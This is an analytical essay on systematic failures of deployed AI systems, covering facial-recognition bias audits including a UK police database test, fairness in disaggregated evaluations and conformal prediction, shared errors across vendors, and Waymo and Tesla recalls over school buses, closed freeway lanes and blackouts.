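Many later audits follow the design of *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs were portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified 6% to 12% of people overall, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Grouping people by gender alone, or by skin tone alone, shows a smaller gap.

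*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test on newer versions of the systems. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17.0% for IBM. It was 31% for Amazon, which the first audit had not covered. Companies that knew about the error were able to reduce it, which is the main advantage of systematic errors over random ones.

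*Gender Shades* also prompted NIST, the US standards agency, to examine how accuracy differs between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST's 2019 report tested 189 facial recognition programs on about 18 million photographs. When comparing two photographs, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some programs from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect the gap.

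Large ratios persist in newer programs. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists for the best-performing system of March 2025. That system's false matches were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Such a ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800.

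*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The programs made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not fully explain it. All five programs had the gap, so a user could not have avoided it by switching between them. The tests took place in 2019 and do not describe current programs.

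### The British police test

The British government published a more recent audit in December 2025. It covers the software that searches the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera. The software scores how similar the picture is to each stored photograph and returns those that score above a threshold.

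For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The collection contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in the other 3,914, so any match in those searches was false.

| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
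|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so a test that looked only for true matches, without a threshold, would have found almost no difference between groups. But the false match rate was more than 100 times as high for Black volunteers as for white volunteers at a threshold of 0.8, and about four times as high at 0.7. The larger ratio is imprecise because white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so their rate of 0.04% corresponds to about one false match. Still, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests.

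Grouping the results by ethnicity alone hides much of the variation. At 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

The errors also cluster on particular people within groups. Each volunteer appeared in about ten photographs. If a false match had been equally likely for every photograph of a Black volunteer, the standard error of the 5.5% would have been about 0.7 percentage points, but the laboratory reports 1.5. By a rough calculation, this implies a ρ of about 0.4 between photographs of the same person. After one false match, another photograph of that person would also produce a false match more than 40% of the time, while most Black volunteers probably had none.

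A false match mainly puts at risk someone in the database who looks like the person in the submitted picture, usually someone from the same group. The harm therefore also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the pictures showed each group in the same proportion as national arrest figures. Black women would appear in about 1% of the pictures but account for 9% of the false top matches, while white men would appear in 69% and account for 29%. The share of searches with a false match would drop from 34% to 13% with the same software, because fewer pictures would show people from groups with high false match rates.

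### What the police did about it

A higher threshold removes the false matches but makes the software miss more true ones, at rates that differ by group. At a threshold of 0.9, the software missed 13.1% of true matches for Black volunteers, 8.7% for white volunteers and 2.1% for Asian volunteers.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Judging that decision requires knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. The laboratory test used sharp photographs, but blurred ones may score poorly even when the right person is in the database, so the police may have lost many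 more true matches than the test suggests.

The government has refused to reveal the current threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software finds more than 99% of true matches at the setting police use, a rate it reached in the test only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. False-match rates may be higher in practice than in the test, because the real database is about 100 times larger and each extra photograph is another chance for a false match.

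The Home Office relies on a trained operator and then an investigating officer to review each match and catch errors. This check is weaker than it appears because the software selects faces that resemble the suspect, which are the ones a person is most likely to confuse. In November 2026, inspectors found that some investigators didn't know the results were leads to check and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the case of a man called Choudhury, whom Thames Valley Police arrested after officers had compared the images themselves. The force told him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

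The tested software dates from 2020, and the government has bought a replacement from Idemia. The replacement found every true match and made no false ones in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described it as "without bias" and promised it to police forces from 2027. The government also plans a watchdog and a requirement for independent bias tests.

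"Without bias" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. If the test included about 110 Black volunteers, as the earlier one did, then by the rule of three the software could still produce false matches for up to about 2.7% of Black people. The result also applies only at certain settings. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to keep to those settings.

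### Whether a gap means the model is defective

Error rates can differ between groups even when a model makes the best possible use of its data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that outcomes may be harder to predict for some groups than for others.

Suppose a model predicts whether two kinds of patients have a disease. Clear cases have a 10% chance of having it, and unclear cases have a 40% chance. The most accurate prediction for every patient is "no disease", which is wrong for 10% of clear cases and 40% of unclear ones. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are clear cases, the model's error rate is 16% for group A and 34% for group B. Within each kind of patient, the error rate is the same for both groups.

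An auditor can check for this by reweighting the patients. If group B's results are weighted so that 80% come from clear cases, its error rate also becomes 16%. The gap disappears because a given kind of patient has the same risk in both groups. If unclear cases had a higher risk in group B than in group A, a gap could remain after reweighting. Other situations require a different comparison. For example, if the disease causes the symptoms in the same way in both groups but is more common in one, the auditor should compare the groups separately among people who have the disease and among people who don't. The right comparison therefore depends on assumptions about what causes what, which Pfohl and colleagues want auditors to state.

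Equal error rates can be misleading too. Suppose one group sees doctors less often than another, so more of its illnesses never appear in medical records. A model trained on those records might predict recorded diagnoses equally well for both groups while underestimating illness in the group that sees doctors less. An audit that used the same records would not detect this error.

This objection is strong for medical predictions, where nobody can know the outcome in advance, but much weaker for the police software. A search for someone who isn't in the database has a definite right answer, and the laboratory photographed its volunteers under the same range of conditions. The replacement's results on similar data also suggest that the gap was avoidable. In the medical example, group B bears more errors even if the model makes the best use of its data, and an extra test for unclear cases could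 reduce the harm.

### Groups defined by illness

The group that bears the errors need not be defined by demographics. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the progress of Alzheimer's disease. From a single visit, the models predict brain and memory measurements one, two and four years later and give a range around each prediction. A doctor might use this range to decide how closely to monitor a patient, so a range that is too narrow could be more harmful than an admission of uncertainty.

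The researchers set the ranges by conformal prediction. This method measures a model's errors on patients left out of its training, finds how wide the ranges needed to be to contain 90% of the true results, and uses that width for new patients. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, the ranges will contain the true result at least 90% of the time on average.

The guarantee offers little protection to small groups. If a group makes up a share π of patients, the ranges could fail for up to 10%/π of its members without violating the 90% guarantee. This limit is 12.5% for a group that includes 80% of patients, but 100% for a group that includes 10%, so the ranges could fail for every member of the smaller group.

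Zhong and colleagues used records of 1,058 people from two long-running studies. Before looking at the results, they chose the highest-risk group for each characteristic, such as people who scored above 4 on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms or had two copies of a gene variant linked to the disease. For groups at high clinical risk, the ranges contained the true value an average of 6.1 percentage points less often than they were designed to (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). For groups defined by age, sex, education or race, the average shortfall was zero.

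That zero is itself an average across demographic groups with different results. The shortfall was about 5 points for people aged 80 and over, and up to 9 points for people with at most 12 years of education, but better results for other groups cancelled these out. An auditor who reported only the demographic average would have missed the shortfalls in these two groups as well as those in the clinical groups.

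The obvious repair is a separate range for each group, but small groups have too few past errors to calculate one reliably. If a group has n patients to calibrate on and the range is as wide as the largest error among them, a new patient's result will fall inside it with probability n/(n + 1). A 90% range therefore needs at least nine patients, and a 95% range needs at least 19. In one of the studies, separate 95% ranges for people with two copies of the gene variant contained the true value at only 58% of visits, compared with 96% for the ordinary ranges.

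Pooling more of the data and setting a minimum width largely solved this, but made the forecasts less precise. For people with dementia scores above 4 in the same study, these changes raised the coverage of the 90% ranges from 82.5% to 90.0% and made the ranges about twice as wide. Those figures come from only 40 visits, so they are much less certain than the average across groups.

### People whom every system fails

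When one system fails someone, they can sometimes use another. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this would help. It used outputs collected from 2020 to 2022, in which commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft processed 1.7 million pieces of text, images and speech. It compared three systems for each task.

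If three systems each fail on 10% of inputs independently, all three will fail on 0.1% and all three will succeed on 72.9%. In every set of systems that Toups and colleagues studied, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs got a wrong answer from every available system.

When one system became more accurate, the gains went mainly to inputs that the other systems already classified correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). Inputs that every system got wrong benefited less than expected. Suppose systems A, B and C all fail on the same 5% of inputs, and A also fails on another 5% that B and C get right. If A's developers fix only the second set, A's error rate halves, but all three systems still fail on the first 5%.

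The researchers also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin problems. On darker skin, the models failed together or succeeded together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on lighter skin they did so slightly less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. This is evidence that the models' shared errors on darker skin came partly from the models and not just from harder pictures. Difficulty also plays a part, since the dermatologists' errors partly predicted the models' errors.

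Most of this evidence is about individual inputs rather than the people who supply them. Three programs that misread one sentence may still read the writer's next sentence correctly. The harm to a person depends on how similar their inputs are. A person's voice or skin tone stays much the same between uses, but the topic of their messages changes.

### Repeated exclusion and the case for lotteries

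A good applicant rejected by one employer for an arbitrary reason can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same program, they will all reject the applicant for that reason. This happened in the hiring simulation, where some applicants got no interviews from any of 20 firms. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that this repetition is what makes an arbitrary decision morally serious.

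They first argue that an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong someone just because it is arbitrary. An employer who rejects applicants for using a certain typeface may be foolish, but those applicants can still apply to other employers. The moral problem arises when the same program, or different programs built on the same data, make decisions across a whole sector, because a person can then lose access to a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. This can happen even if error rates are equal across races and sexes, so an audit by group would not find the people who lose out. They may share only some odd combination of features that no law protects.

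Programs from different developers also share errors, so using different programs would help less than one might hope. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes adding chance to decisions about scarce goods, such as places on a job training scheme, where some people with a good claim must go without.

The argument draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Institutions can't divide a training place between people, but they can give each person a chance of getting it. If one person's claim is only slightly stronger than another's, always choosing the first gives the second nothing, while a weighted lottery gives both a chance roughly in proportion to their claims. Machine learning adds another reason to use a lottery.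 Equally accurate models can rank the same two people in opposite orders, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one of them has the stronger claim.

Suppose five lenders use the same scoring program, and each has enough money for half its applicants. If each approves the top half, someone just below the cut-off is refused by all five. Suppose instead that each lender accepts the highest scorers, refuses the lowest, and draws lots among the applicants in the middle, who each have a 50% chance. If the lenders draw separately, an applicant in the middle has about a 3% chance of five refusals (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The lenders approve as many loans as before, but errors near the cut-off fall on different people each time instead of on the same people at every lender.

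If the scores distinguish good borrowers from bad ones within the middle group, a lottery will lead to more unpaid loans, and some people with weaker claims will get loans ahead of people with stronger ones. Lenders can limit both problems by holding the lottery only where the scores carry little information, but they would have to measure where that is.

A lottery also preserves any bias in the scores that set the chances. If the program underrates every applicant from one neighbourhood, they may score below the range where the lottery applies and still get five refusals. An institution that kept no record of the draws could pass off a biased refusal as bad luck. Applicants may also find a refusal by lot harder to accept than one with a stated reason, even if that reason is poor.

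The proposal does not apply when everyone could receive the right answer. If a program misses a disease in darker skin, repairing the program would be much better than spreading the missed diagnoses more evenly. The case for choosing at random is strongest when some people must be refused and the ranking near the cut-off is little better than a guess.

### Groups that nobody labelled

An auditor can compare only the groups recorded in the data, and can miss a failure even when the relevant traits are recorded. Suppose a program is wrong about 10% of older women and 10% of younger men, and never wrong about anyone else. If the four combinations of age and sex are equal in size, the error rate is 5% for women, men, older people and younger people, so separate comparisons by sex and by age would find no gap.

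Conditions such as bad lighting can combine with demographic features in the same way. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested two types of network that guess gender from photographs, using three public collections. They grouped the photographs by lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses, and by race and age where the data allowed. Accuracy for the worst combination was 26.43 percentage points below the overall figure. Comparing demographic groups alone hid much of the problem. Retraining the networks with several methods, including Group DRO, narrowed some of the gaps, but no method worked consistently across all the collections and both types of network.

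Finer groups quickly become too small to measure. Seven ethnic categories, nine age bands and three yes-or-no conditions make 504 combinations. An audit with 10,000 photographs would average about 20 per combination, and a program that got all 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14% for that group. Aslam and colleagues therefore left out groups below a minimum size. This avoids false alarms but excludes the rarest groups, for which training data is likely to be scarcest.

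The British police test has a gap of this kind. Its researchers retook out-of-focus phone pictures, but the inspectors found officers submitting images that were blurred or showed several faces, as Bot Mutiny reports. If blur causes more false matches for some groups than for others, the published rates would not show it.

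## The record of driverless cars: a good average with recurring failures

American operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to the federal government and file a recall when they find a safety defect, so their cars have a longer public record than most AI systems. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But in the autumn of 2025 its cars began driving past stopped school buses, and in 2026 they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes.

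### How Waymo compares its cars with people

The human figure comes from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. They also raise the human figure for crashes with any injury, because people fail to report about 32% of those crashes to the police.

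That last adjustment explains only part of the gap. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be about 700, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer.

The 95% figure implies that Waymo had three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The evidence for individual cities is even weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

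Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. Their total mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for cars that never kill anyone. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, has long warned against assuming that a lower injury rate means a lower death rate.

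Another objection is that the average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, they still led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

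Waymo did most of this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, so other researchers can repeat the calculations. For injuries on city streets, the gap is so large that accounting for these objections is unlikely to reverse it.

The average conceals differences between kinds of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes, including those in which another driver hit the Waymo, made up nearly half of its total.

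These figures leave out both of the failures that led to the most official action. They count only crashes, so they omit cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone, and they exclude freeways, where the other failure occurred.

### The school-bus case

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped, because a child may cross the road.

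In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo traces its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

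On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. It halted, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed close to children getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA had only one report at that point, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged that there had probably been earlier incidents.

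The school district in Austin, Texas, had been collecting its own reports. According to The Robot Report, it wrote to Waymo that five incidents had occurred after the company promised that new software would solve the problem, and it asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo's cars received the new software gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five incidents may have involved cars that did not have it yet.

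Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service. Its chief safety officer acknowledged that the cars should do better but pointed out that they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The formal filing on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

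On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes a different sequence of events this time. The empty car, travelling towards the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

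Three other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo sent its question, a fourth passed before the answer came, and a fifth followed the Waymo. The account describes them only as passenger vehicles, but people were presumably driving them. If so, the software did better than those five drivers until a person gave it the wrong answer.

Whether this was the same failure again depends on whether the remote workers count as part of the system. On this occasion, the software apparently did not repeat the mistake that led to the recall. But Waymo designed the cars to rely on remote workers, and a parent at the bus stop would have seen a Waymo pass the bus, as other Waymos had in the autumn. The worker might well have answered correctly if asked again, so this failure resembles the train drivers' missed signals.

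On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The agency has not published the total or concluded that the remedy failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

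The agency's finding that most incidents came after the fix shows that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 27 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

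### Closed lanes, floods and hand signals

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026 for failures tied to particular situations.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Kept cars away from roads likely to flood |
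| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | New software and better information on planned closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped using freeways |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals at junctions | New software |

The vehicle counts rise mainly because the fleet was growing. Each count includes every car that shared a fault, whether or not it had an incident. The flood recall, for example, followed a single event. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles because any of them might have done the same.

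The 13 construction-zone incidents listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened on just three days. One was in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more followed on 19 April, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. If each mile had carried the same small risk, seven failures in one region on one day would have been extremely unlikely. But roadworks can stay in place for hours, so cars running the same software may meet almost the same situation one after another.

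In several of these cases, the car had detected at least part of the hazard but gave it too little weight. The car in the flood recall had detected the water. Waymo attributes the construction-zone failures partly to cars prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards, and the school-bus failures to cars prioritising getting out of the way. More training pictures of buses or cones might therefore not have been enough.

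Waymo stopped freeway trips after the May incidents, began updating the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. But eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Around the same time, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to try to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

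California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas that had the service, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the state acted on a recurring pattern before anyone had been hurt.

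The hand-signal recall did follow a collision. A Waymo car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at or near junctions, and some blocked traffic. The company suspended its service until the next day.

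Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that the remote staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

A test of one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem. Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and each of its 500 cars normally sends one an hour. About eight requests arrive each minute, which the staff can easily handle. If a blackout makes every car send a request every five minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the cars begin to queue. Each car behaves just as it did in the test, but the cars now fail together because they depend on the same staff.

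Stoppages like this add little to injury statistics because a stationary car seldom hurts anyone directly. They are more likely to cause harm by blocking roads, which matters most when fire engines and ambulances are busy.

### Recurring patterns at Tesla

Federal inquiries into Tesla have also focused on particular situations. They concern Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance systems that steer and brake but require the driver to supervise. Each crash therefore involves a failure by the driver as well as the software, which makes Tesla's record harder to interpret than Waymo's.

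In August 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or Tesla's cruise control drove into scenes where emergency crews were working. Most happened after dark. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention. Four months later, the agency opened another inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had since crashed. Waymo's failures around school buses also led to a recall, followed by further incidents and a second inquiry.

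An inquiry that began in October 2024 covered four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another, which began in October 2025, covered traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights. Several of those violations happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the junction repeatedly triggered the error.

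These cases can't show what share of Tesla's failures are systematic. NHTSA looks for defects, so a group of similar crashes is much more likely to prompt an inquiry than the same number of unrelated ones. Its files would therefore contain many groups of similar crashes even if most errors were random.

### The dispute over averages

One view is that the number of people hurt matters most. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road until they are perfect would allow injuries they could have prevented. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Defenders of driverless cars add that a company can correct a fault in every car at once, whereas each human driver has to learn individually.

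Koopman considers a better average necessary but not sufficient. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* and in later work, he argues that a company should not use lives saved elsewhere to excuse a hazard it knows will recur, or to excuse shifting risk onto already vulnerable people. Courts and police treat human drivers similarly. A driver who kept passing stopped school buses could not avoid a penalty by pointing to twenty years of otherwise safe driving.

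For total injuries, the record strongly supports the first view. If all 25 violations recorded by schools in Austin and Atlanta had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 208, still 80% below the human figure. If all 25 injuries had been serious, the cars would have had 28 serious-injury crashes instead of three, about half the human figure.

The same calculation supports Koopman's objection. If twenty-five children had been hurt at bus stops in two cities, the headline figure for injuries would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. A school district can't use an average that changes so little to judge whether its pupils are safe.

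It is less clear that Waymo has shifted risk onto children. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists overall therefore appear to be safer, but these figures do not separate children from adults or bus stops from other places. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five apparently did in the January incident. Establishing that Waymo has made bus stops more dangerous would require evidence that its cars pass a larger share of the stopped buses they meet than human drivers do. Waymo says its safety board considered the human rate before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include that rate or the company's own.

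A software fix does reach every car, and Waymo delivered the school-bus fix to its fleet in 12 days. But the August update that caused the fault had also reached most of the fleet within about a month. Violations continued after the school-bus fix, and cars entered closed freeway lanes again about three months after the construction-zone fix. Fast delivery helps only if the fix covers the situations that cars will encounter next. This is hard to establish in advance for learned systems, as the repairs to the Go program KataGo also showed.

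Waymo could also avoid the situation until it was confident in the repair, as it did with flooded roads and eventually with freeways. Its cars could still provide most of their safety benefit on other streets. The Austin school district had asked for a similar pause at the times when buses load and unload. This would have prevented Waymo's violations at those times, though some passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead, who might also have passed the buses. Even so, the benefit of driverless taxis in Austin does not depend on running them at those hours. The cars' good average safety record is a good reason not to ban them altogether, but only a weak reason not to restrict them where they are known to fail.

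### What incident reports cannot show

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing both the number of incidents and how often the cars met the same situation. Waymo's 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta would be a failure rate of 2.5% if its cars came across 1,000 stopped school buses there, but 0.025% if they came across 100,000. The first rate would be alarming, while the second might be lower than human drivers' rate.

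Austin's high total may partly reflect better detection. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without such cameras would report fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way. Similarly, Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March doesn't rule out further violations, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

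A crash report also doesn't show what would have happened with another driver or on another attempt. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. An attentive human driver might have stopped in time or hit the child harder. Engineers can estimate what would have happened by replaying the car's recordings in a simulator with small changes. These replays would also show whether the software fails every time or only occasionally.

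Waymo could also use its recordings to find the missing number of encounters with school buses. It would need to identify the buses without relying on its driving software, because otherwise the count would leave out any bus the software failed to recognise.
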